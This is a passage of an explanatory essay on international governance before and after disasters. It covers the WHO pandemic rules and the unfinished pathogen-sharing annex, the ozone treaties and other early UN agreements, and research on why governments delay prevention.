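The United States preferred to amend the existing Regulations, and Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, credits it with starting that process. The two negotiations ran in parallel. The Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, and they entered into force on 19 September 2025 without ratification. The South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, explains that states had until 19 July to reject them. The United States and a few others did so, mostly to assert national sovereignty.

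The amendments create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) lists its conditions, which include a threat that a disease will spread across borders and strain health systems. Each state must also have a national authority to coordinate how it applies the rules, and a new committee of states will help. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) calls the improvements significant. But governments did not adopt the panel's earlier proposal to let WHO send investigators into any country at short notice. As in nuclear safety, they accepted more duties to inform and cooperate but no general right of inspection.

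An Ebola outbreak tested the amended Regulations in 2026. On 17 May Tedros declared an international emergency over cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had done so before convening an expert committee. The contrast with 2014 suggests that the criticism had an effect. But an early declaration helps only if the disease is found early, and this virus had already been circulating for some time before anyone detected it. It was also spreading in an area with heavy fighting, and no vaccine against this species of Ebola had been approved. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo by 17 November.

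### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

The Assembly missed its original deadline of May 2024 for the new treaty. It adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, as WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) reports. A committee had approved the text the previous day by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions.

The agreement requires states to plan for pandemics, monitor diseases that pass from animals to people, protect health workers and help spread the production of medicines and vaccines across more regions. Phrases such as "as appropriate" qualify many of these duties. Companies would transfer technology only on terms they agreed to. The agreement contains no penalties, and it states that WHO may not order a country to impose lockdowns or vaccinate people.

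Its most original part is a system for sharing pathogens and the products that companies make from them. Countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation. WHO would distribute these according to need.

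Supporters consider the agreement a real gain even without strong enforcement. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Why Multilateralism Needs More Solidarity* describes it as the first international agreement to oblige countries to work towards more diverse manufacturing of medical products. The United States took no part in the final negotiations. In CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, a policy expert named Kavanagh argued that this "may be the best-case scenario" if other countries could come together, though the agreement's value would depend on how they carried it out.

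For now, the stronger argument is that the pandemic agreement changes little. Its binding rules have many qualifications and may not change what governments do under pressure, and the duty that would burden companies and rich countries most is in the unfinished part. The amended International Health Regulations are less ambitious, but they are in force.

### The unfinished annex

In May 2025 governments left the details of the sharing system to an annex, which they planned to complete within a year. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) explains that the agreement cannot open for signature until governments adopt the annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to MyJoyOnline. The agreement therefore had no signatures or ratifications in early December 2026, five years after governments decided to negotiate it.

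Negotiators missed the deadline of May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year. They mainly disagree over what a company must promise before it can use a pathogen. African countries want access and benefits to be "two inseparable pillars". *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes their proposed "federated model", in which samples and data would stay with countries or regions. A manufacturer would have to sign an access agreement there and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them.

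Opponents argue that attaching conditions to every sample could slow research when speed matters most. Some negotiators also doubt that the conditions would work, because manufacturers may be able to get a pathogen's genetic sequence elsewhere. Pakistan replied that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share more readily if they can see what they get in return. A slow system would defeat its purpose, but countries have little reason to share quickly if they expect nothing back.

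This dispute is older than COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Four years later WHO's members agreed on a sharing arrangement, but only for influenza viruses with pandemic potential.

Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that a meeting in September 2026 was still discussing basic questions, such as which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. After two weeks of negotiations in November, the Brazilian co-chair of the talks, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment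 to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

### Why did the largest disaster lead to such a slow result?

Governments agreed on the nuclear conventions of 1986 in only five months, but those conventions mainly oblige states to share information. After COVID-19, governments were negotiating over who would get scarce vaccines and who would pay. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while rich countries were already giving boosters. COVAX, an international scheme to distribute vaccines fairly, had struggled to buy doses because richer governments had ordered so many in advance. Poorer countries learned not to rely on promises of solidarity and wanted binding contracts, while richer countries saw that voters expect their own government to supply them first. This unequal access is probably the main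 reason for the deadlock over the annex.

The dispute over the virus's origin did more damage to relations between the great powers. American and Chinese officials blamed each other's countries from early 2020, and WHO, which depended on both for information and money, was caught between them. In 2025 a WHO expert group found that the available evidence favoured a natural jump from animals to people. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided all the information the group had requested.

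The United States, which had been WHO's largest funder, left the organisation on 22 January 2026. The American health department's statement, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), blames WHO's "mishandling of the COVID-19 pandemic that arose out of Wuhan, China". Rubio and Kennedy, in *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health*, accuse WHO of obstructing information that could have saved American lives. The pandemic led most governments to give WHO more to do, but it was the United States' stated reason for leaving. American companies could still join the sharing system, but their government would have no duty to support it.

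By 2026 public attention had also shifted to other problems. ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026) reports that wars, natural disasters and AI had displaced pandemics at the General Assembly's annual meeting of world leaders. At a special session on 25 September, governments could not reach consensus even on a non-binding declaration. The European Union wanted more on financial accountability, Germany a stronger focus on prevention, and the United States objected to references to the annex, among other things. The Assembly passed the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to three, with two abstentions. A July draft acknowledged that the world was "still insufficiently prepared".

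In September, a few days before the special session, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) carried a warning against further delay from one of the agreement's architects. But several delegations told Ramakrishnan, who writes for an advocacy group that generally supports developing countries, that there was no reason to rush when so much was at stake. This can be a sensible position for a poorer country, since it may not get another chance to bargain over vaccines until the next pandemic.

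## When has the UN acted before a catastrophe?

The agreements to protect the ozone layer are the best evidence against the claim that international rules follow disasters. In March 1985 governments agreed on a treaty to protect the layer, although nobody had yet shown that anything was damaging it. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main suspected chemicals, before there was conclusive evidence against them.

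### A treaty about a hypothesis

Ozone is a form of oxygen found mostly in the stratosphere, about 25 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts. The suspected chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), seemed unusually safe because they are not flammable or poisonous. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and plastic foam, and to clean electronic circuits.

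In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs threatened the ozone layer because they are so stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can then destroy thousands of ozone molecules. *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, by Albritton, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), adds that most of these compounds stay in the atmosphere for about a century. Ozone losses would therefore continue for a long time even if emissions stopped immediately.

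American companies reacted before their government did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and others followed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. According to *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, the United States banned non-essential uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978. European governments rejected this approach, and their companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans.

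UNEP's governing council backed a programme on risks to the ozone layer in April 1975. A World Plan of Action followed in 1976, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40*, or in 1977, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025). The plan called for research, monitoring, and ways to compare the costs and benefits of controls. In 1981 UNEP decided to draft a convention.

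The scientific case then appeared to weaken. In 1982 and 1983, the US National Academy of Sciences reduced its estimate of ozone loss from about 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Governments nevertheless continued to negotiate and adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985.

Twenty states signed the convention, and most were slow to ratify it. They promised "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, but the treaty mainly covered cooperation on research and monitoring and did not restrict any chemical. As EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* explains, a resolution adopted with it allowed UNEP to start negotiating a protocol that would restrict chemicals. The convention showed foresight, but governments had not yet agreed to anything expensive.

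### What did the ozone hole change?

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, three British scientists reported in the journal Nature that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Scientists had expected a gradual decline and could not explain a loss this large. Some suspected CFCs, while others thought the cause was natural.

Maxwell and Briscoe call the ozone hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", and think it broke a stalemate over regulation. It gave journalists and environmental groups an image that a gradual trend could not. One campaigner warned of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire".

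The scientists advising the negotiators did not rely on the ozone hole. Albritton writes that nobody cited it as a reason for the protocol, because scientists had not agreed on its cause. They had not agreed on ozone measurements from the rest of the world either. Satellites showed large losses at high altitudes, but their sensors drifted, and dust from a volcanic eruption in 1982 might have distorted some readings from the ground.

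The advisers therefore relied on computer models. If emissions kept growing by 3 per cent a year, the models predicted that the world would lose about 10 per cent of its ozone in less than 75 years. Freezing emissions would limit the average loss to at most about 2 per cent, but this would not be enough to protect northern countries, because the loss would reach 4 per cent at Madrid's latitude and 7 per cent at Oslo's.

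Public alarm may also have mattered less than people now assume. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. The ozone hole could still have had an influence, since it may have worried officials and company managers more than it worried voters.

The evidence is mixed on whether the ozone hole influenced DuPont. In September 1986 the company announced that it would support a protocol limiting emissions worldwide. It did not mention the hole in its statement, and said that measurements showed no persistent change in total ozone. Its main reasons were that CFC production was growing again and that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth. But Montague, an American environmental writer, reported in a December 1986 newsletter that a company spokesman had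 cited the loss of ozone over the South Pole.

The ozone hole probably made the Montreal Protocol stronger and brought it about sooner, but it is not clear that the hole triggered it. By the time the hole was reported, UNEP had permission to start negotiations, CFC production was rising, and a 1977 American law favoured regulation despite scientific uncertainty. The hole was also not a disaster like Chernobyl, since nobody could identify people it had killed. The protocol is best classed as a rule that followed a measured warning, although its scientific advisers based their case mainly on a forecast.

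### Why the United States and DuPont supported controls

The American government was the main advocate of deep cuts in 1987, but it was divided. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified records, shows that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted a 50 per cent cut. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, led a group of officials who questioned the science and opposed cutting more than 20 per cent.

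In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical of regulation, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, and that the benefits would be roughly a hundred times the costs. A further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also seemed worthwhile. These figures depended on uncertain long-range projections, but the ratio was so high that even a large error would not have reversed the conclusion.

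On 18 June President Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had approved every option that the State Department wanted. His reasons are not fully clear from the records. The economists' study and the secretary of state, George Shultz, probably influenced him. Officials also feared that without a treaty the courts would force the United States to regulate alone, which would put American companies at a disadvantage.

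DuPont had the same fear, but it also stood to gain from international regulation. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and for more than a decade they had been unable to raise prices faster than inflation. The substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as the most common CFCs, so few customers would buy them voluntarily. Regulation would create a market for them, and DuPont expected its research to give it an advantage. In its 1986 statement, it estimated that substitutes could be ready in about five years if companies had an incentive to develop them.

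Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances between companies and environmentalists coalitions of "the green and the greedy". The description fits, though DuPont was slow to accept that CFCs had to be eliminated. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the company announced a complete phase-out in March 1988, only three weeks after its chairman had ruled one out. In those three weeks, a panel of scientists had published strong evidence against CFCs.

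### A protocol designed to be tightened

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, nine months after formal negotiations began. It covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Industrialised countries had to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20 per cent, rising to 50 per cent by the end of the century. They agreed only to freeze halons.

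The protocol banned its members from trading in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. Otherwise, a company could have moved production to a country outside the treaty and exported from there. The ban also meant that a country that refused to join would lose more of its suppliers and customers as other countries joined. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so a few small countries could not end up bound by themselves. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

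Developing countries had ten extra years to meet each obligation, because they had released very little of the CFCs already in the atmosphere and wanted refrigerators too. India and China still delayed joining because of the cost of switching to substitutes. EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer* credits a special fund with eventually persuading the reluctant countries. Governments agreed on the fund in London in 1990. It has since supported more than 10,000 projects worth over $4.2 billion, according to IISD. But richer countries refused to make their companies license the new technology.

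Many treaties provide for later review of their terms, but the Montreal Protocol also made its own terms fairly easy to change. Panels of experts regularly assess the science, the substitutes and the environmental effects. The parties can then speed up cuts to a listed chemical by a decision that binds all of them without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which states must ratify.

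Governments used these procedures almost immediately. Benedick, the former chief American negotiator, recalled in 2001 that the "smoking gun" linking CFCs to the ozone hole arrived in March 1988. The same month, the scientists' panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere too. In London in 1990, governments replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward. The list of controlled chemicals later grew from eight to more than 90.

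Governments therefore accepted a moderate cut based on a forecast, and a complete ban only once they had measured the damage. They would probably not have agreed to a ban in 1987, but by 1990 they had a working treaty to amend, and industry had begun to prepare for the change. Parts of the change were also easier than DuPont had expected. Electronics companies, for instance, switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to avoid cleaning instead of waiting for a new solvent.

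### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats a 2022 scientific assessment's forecast that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

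The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later, an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica made the hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) quotes an estimate that this hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had been at their peak levels.

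The treaty also has a gap because it exempts CFCs and similar substances that companies use as raw materials for other chemicals. The negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that continuing emissions from industry are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

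### Climate change: early and weak

Governments tried to repeat this success with climate change. UNEP and WMO set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. Resources' *Negotiating Agreements on Global Change* notes that a 1988 conference in Toronto and heads of state who met in The Hague and Paris in 1989 called for an international response. In May 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which entered into force in March 1994.

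No single disaster led to the climate convention, so it counts as early action. But its main commitment was only an "aim" for industrialised countries to return their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels, and the United States made sure that this target was not binding. As with ozone, states planned to add stricter rules in a protocol, which they adopted in Kyoto in 1997. The United States never ratified it, and it set no emission limits for developing countries. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990.

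Climate change was a much harder problem than ozone depletion. A handful of companies dominated CFC production, and CFCs made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and no oil or coal company could expect to dominate the market for their replacements. Benedick also points out that the ozone negotiators had a fairly clear idea of the harm and when it would come, while the timing and severity of climate damage were much less certain. That difference matters, but economic interests probably explain more, since emissions are still high even though much of the uncertainty has gone.

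### Bans on weapons before their use

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and forbids countries to claim the Moon. The General Assembly had set up a committee on the peaceful uses of outer space in 1959, two years after the first satellite. In 1963 the Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the committee later negotiated the treaty from American and Soviet drafts.

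No orbiting weapon had ever harmed anyone, but governments had seen the damage a nuclear explosion in space could do. In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion put out streetlights in Hawaii, and the radiation it left behind disabled several satellites. The Cuban missile crisis followed three months later, and in 1963 a separate treaty banned nuclear tests in space.

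The superpowers also gave up little by agreeing to the ban, because missiles on land or in submarines were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than bombs in orbit. The treaty does not cover missiles that only pass through space, and the Soviet Union later deployed one designed to travel part of the way around the Earth. The treaty also has no system for inspecting satellites. In 2024, after American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

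Blinding lasers came closer to being used in war before states banned them. In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. They added it to a 1980 UN convention on particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons, which was designed so that new categories of weapon could be added (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024, *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*). States have since held talks on autonomous weapons under the same convention.

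Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts to study it. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes, and the American army was developing a rifle-mounted one. The United States had opposed a ban but changed its position shortly before the conference and cancelled the army's laser.

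Campaigners could describe the harm precisely before it happened on a large scale, and armies did not yet depend on the weapon. The protocol also let armies keep the lasers they valued most, which they use to find targets, measure distances or disable sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident.

### Asteroid warnings

Asteroids have always been a danger, but astronomers have only recently become able to find and track most of the large ones. Pieces of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994 and left dark marks as large as the Earth, which made the danger easier to take seriously. In 2001 the UN's space committee set up a team to prepare an international response to asteroids.

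The team recommended two networks: the International Asteroid Warning Network, which connects observatories and issues alerts, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which brings together space agencies that might be able to deflect an asteroid. Delegates were meeting in Vienna to discuss the proposals on 15 February 2013, when an undetected asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Broken glass and other effects of the blast injured about 1,500 people.

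The General Assembly welcomed the recommendations in December 2013. The team had been working for twelve years and had already written its proposals when the Chelyabinsk explosion occurred earlier that year, so the explosion did not prompt them, though it may have ended any remaining doubts.

The warning network had its first serious test with 2024 YR4, an asteroid that astronomers discovered on 27 December 2024. Early estimates put it between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. In January 2025 its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1 per cent, the threshold for an alert, and the network notified governments. The estimate peaked at about 3 per cent in February, then fell almost to zero within a week as astronomers made more observations.

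Rhodes and Kemp find that the UN's arrangements cover detecting and deflecting asteroids reasonably well but do less to prepare countries for an impact. The arrangements also impose no binding duties. Governments had little reason to oppose the arrangements, since nobody profits from asteroids, and scientists and space agencies were already doing most of the work.

### Ships and cars without drivers

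Two UN bodies have recently written rules for automation before any major disaster. In both cases, much of the pressure came from companies and governments that wanted to use the technology but found that existing rules hindered them.

Shipping treaties assume that a ship has a captain and crew on board. In 2017 nine countries, including Norway, Japan and the United States, asked the IMO to examine how its rules would apply to ships that people control from land or that steer themselves. The review, which ended in 2021, found that governments first had to settle basic questions, such as who counts as the master of a ship with nobody on it and what qualifications a remote operator needs.

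The IMO then began to write a code for autonomous cargo ships. It planned a voluntary version for May 2026, after which governments and companies would report their experience with it. A compulsory version is due by July 2030 and would take effect in January 2032. No serious accident with an autonomous ship prompted this work. Companies in Norway and Japan were already building or testing such ships, which could not easily trade between countries without common rules.

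Self-steering cars went through a similar process at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose forum on vehicle regulations also includes countries such as Japan and South Korea. An older UN regulation allowed a car to steer itself only at speeds up to 10 kilometres an hour, for example while parking. In many countries, manufacturers could not sell a more capable system until governments changed the rules.

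In June 2020 the forum adopted a regulation on automated lane-keeping, which entered into force in January 2021. It initially covered motorway driving at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and the forum later raised the limit to 130. The car must be able to hand control back to the driver and stop safely if the driver does not respond. It must also record when the system is in use. Countries that apply the regulation must accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer does not need a separate approval in each country.

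The forum then drafted broader rules for self-driving cars, with a vote planned for June 2026. UN vehicle regulations normally take about half a year to enter into force, so even if the vote happens on time, the new rules would not apply until early 2027.

Some deaths preceded the rules on automated driving. A Tesla driver died in Florida in 2016 while using the car's driver-assistance system, and in 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. These deaths made safety more urgent, but commercial demand better explains why governments wrote a regulation that allowed more automation than before, much as expected growth in air travel explains the founding of ICAO.

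### What did early action require?

| Rule | What had already happened | What it cost governments or companies |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | A nuclear test had damaged satellites | A weapon that neither superpower badly needed |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | No confirmed damage to the ozone layer | Almost nothing |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Severe ozone loss over Antarctica, with the cause unproven | Half of CFC use in industrialised countries |
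| Climate convention, 1992 | Rising carbon dioxide and some warming | No fixed amount |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Companies and armies were developing the weapons | A few weapons programmes |
| Asteroid networks, 2013 | An explosion injured about 1,500 people late in the talks | Very little |
| Automated lane-keeping, 2020 | Individual deaths on the roads | Safety requirements, in return for access to markets |

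In most of these cases restraint was easy, usually because few people depended on the technology yet. This is a reason to act early, since a government can give up an unfinished weapon more easily than one that its army already uses. It also makes several of the cases weaker evidence of foresight than they first appear. In the Outer Space Treaty, for example, rivals agreed not to do something that neither particularly wanted to do.

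The Montreal Protocol is the most important case of the UN acting before a catastrophe. CFCs were in thousands of products, and cutting them threatened an established industry. Governments accepted the cuts because producers had identified substitutes, the estimated benefits were enormous, and the largest producer preferred a global treaty to regulation by the United States alone. Without any one of these conditions, the protocol would probably have been weaker or later. Climate negotiators also had an expert panel and a framework convention, but they had no cheap substitute for fossil fuels.

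Measurement helped with ozone and asteroids, where governments could track a number and agree in advance what changes in it meant. It was less important for blinding lasers, because people could understand what the weapon would do to a soldier's eyes without a long series of data.

All of these rules came from forums that already existed. The space committee was seven years old when it took up the treaty drafts, and UNEP had been working on ozone for a decade before the Vienna Convention. Such a forum can have a text ready when governments become willing to agree, but it cannot make reluctant ones agree, as the climate convention shows.

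Commercial demand was decisive only for ships and cars, where companies needed common rules before they could sell or operate the new technology abroad. Such demand gets governments to negotiate early, but the companies asking for rules also have most of the technical knowledge and want permission to proceed. The result is therefore more likely to be standards for using a technology than a decision not to use it.

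## Why do governments tend to wait for a disaster?

Governments have mostly acted early when they had to give up little money or control to do so. When safety required more, they have often waited, even after experts had described the danger, so ignorance seldom fully explains the delay. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, but most of their evidence comes from American politics or laboratory games, and some of it applies to the UN much better than the rest.

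### Attention

Ministers and parliaments can deal with only a few problems at once. In a 1984 book, the American political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams: problems that compete for officials' attention, solutions that people are promoting, and politics, which includes who is in office and what the public seems to want. When a recognised problem, a ready solution and political support coincide, advocates have a short time, which Kingdon called a "policy window", to get their solution adopted. Statistics can draw attention to a problem, but Kingdon thought a more dramatic "focusing event", such as a disaster, was often needed as well.

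The nuclear conventions of 1986 fit the description closely. The IAEA had already published guidelines, Chernobyl made the problem impossible to ignore, and the new Soviet leadership was willing to negotiate.

Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, made the idea easier to test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Birkland's focusing events are sudden and fairly rare. They do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, they affect a particular place or community, and the public and officials learn of them at almost the same time. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also lead groups to mobilise, some to widen the issue and others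 to contain it.

The response to a disaster depends partly on who is ready to use it to argue for change. In the United States, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for earthquake research and stronger buildings. Hurricanes had fewer such advocates, and Congress concentrated on relief. In the UN system, the agencies' own staff have often been the advocates. Eklund, for example, wanted nuclear conventions seven years before governments did.

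However, attention does not reliably produce rules. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States repeatedly reach the top of the agenda without leading to much new law, because opposing groups compete to define the problem. They also cite research which found that a single event seldom opens a policy window, and that windows tend to open as experience of similar events accumulates. The run of tanker accidents that rescued MARPOL is an example. Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand which ones will matter, so the theory is better at explaining past windows than at predicting future ones.

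COVID-19 shows another limit. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it fit the definition poorly, since it was not sudden in the way an earthquake is, it spread worldwide, and American health officials knew about it before the public did. It still dominated Congress, but the eleven laws passed between March and August 2020 dealt with testing, care and the economic damage, and none tried to prevent another pandemic. The researchers were writing during the pandemic, so they could not say whether prevention would come later.

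They also counted how often new diseases came up between 1995 and 2020 in the Congressional Record, which reports what members say in Congress. H5N1 bird flu never infected more than about 120 people a year, yet it clearly increased the attention Congress paid to new diseases. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, with more than 28,000 cases, had no statistically significant effect on Congress's attention, though it did increase coverage in the New York Times. Legislators evidently sometimes respond to what an outbreak might become, and the number of victims is a poor guide to its political effect.

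### Do voters reward prevention?

A leader who pays for flood defences may get no credit when a flood does little damage. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for this effect in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared the vote for the president's party in more than 3,000 counties with what the federal government had spent there on natural disasters in the previous three years. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions at each election.

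When disaster relief spending in a US county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained an estimated 0.77 percentage points in its share of the vote. At that rate, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

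This was probably a bad bargain for the public. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle. They put the total at about $15, after allowing for interest and the gradual deterioration of whatever the money had built. These are averages, and an extra dollar would probably prevent less damage, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. The standard error implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the $7 estimate, though the spending would have paid for itself even at $1.60.

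Relief in the year before an election had much the same effect as relief over three years, so short memories alone do not explain the voters' behaviour. Voters rewarded only payments to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, and not money for clearing debris. They may have been responding more to receiving money than to relief itself. The data are insufficient to test this, because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals.

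More recent surveys contradict the idea that voters dislike prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found strong support for it, even in the groups where opposition was highest. The three researchers surveyed 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a follow-up survey in 2023, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). When people had to choose, 69 per cent preferred prevention and 20 per cent relief. A majority wanted to spend more on prevention even if it meant higher taxes.

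Politicians may be misreading these voters. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor report a survey experiment in which the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. State legislators were open to spending more on preparedness, but the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* adds that they were more willing to spend on relief.

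The election results and the surveys can both be right, because surveys tell people about prevention before asking what they think of it, but a voter may have received a relief payment and never heard of the new levee upstream. *Prevention or relief?* describes an experiment designed to separate preference from awareness. Americans read about a policy for a fictional community threatened by a flood, and they did not support relief more than prevention. Voters may also have reasons to be cautious about prevention policies. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* reports research by Talbot Andrews and colleagues showing that voters trust leaders less when they know those leaders can personally benefit from the policies they support.

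All this evidence comes from one country, and it explains budgets better than treaties. Few voters know how their government voted on a standard in ICAO's Council, and the Soviet Union neglected the faults in its reactors even though it had no competitive elections. Electoral reward matters more for expensive promises, such as giving up vaccine doses in a pandemic.

### Letting others pay

Even a government that wants prevention may prefer other countries to pay for it. Suppose ten similar states can each spend 10 on reducing a shared danger, and each state's effort protects all ten. Before any disaster, each government estimates that one state's effort would reduce every state's expected loss by 0.6. After a disaster, each raises the estimate to 3.

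| For each state | Before the disaster | After the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of prevention | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from acting alone | 0.6 | 3 |
| Gain if all ten act | 6 | 30 |
| Net result if all ten act | −4 | +20 |
| Net result of staying out while the other nine act | +5.4 | +27 |

Before the disaster, a treaty looks like a bad deal even if every state would comply, because each would pay 10 to gain 6. Afterwards each would pay 10 to gain 30, so a treaty is worth signing. But each state still does better by not complying. A state that acts alone pays 10 to gain only 3, and if the other nine comply, it ends up with 27 by doing nothing and 20 by doing its share.

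After the disaster, a group of four states could still go ahead. Each would pay 10 and gain 12, while the six outsiders would gain 12 without paying. If nine states had joined, any penalty above 7 for staying out would make it worthwhile for the tenth to join. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked this way. Most safety treaties that followed disasters contain no such penalty.

The example assumes that states are alike and that each can enjoy the others' efforts for free. This is roughly true of greenhouse gases but not of aviation, where other countries may refuse to let a country's airlines land if it neglects them. The example also explains delays in adopting expensive rules much better than delays in adopting cheap ones. If prevention cost 1 instead of 10, all ten states would gain from a treaty even before the disaster. Telling other countries about a nuclear accident costs very little,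 so free-riding cannot explain why the IAEA's Board refused conventions after Three Mile Island.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

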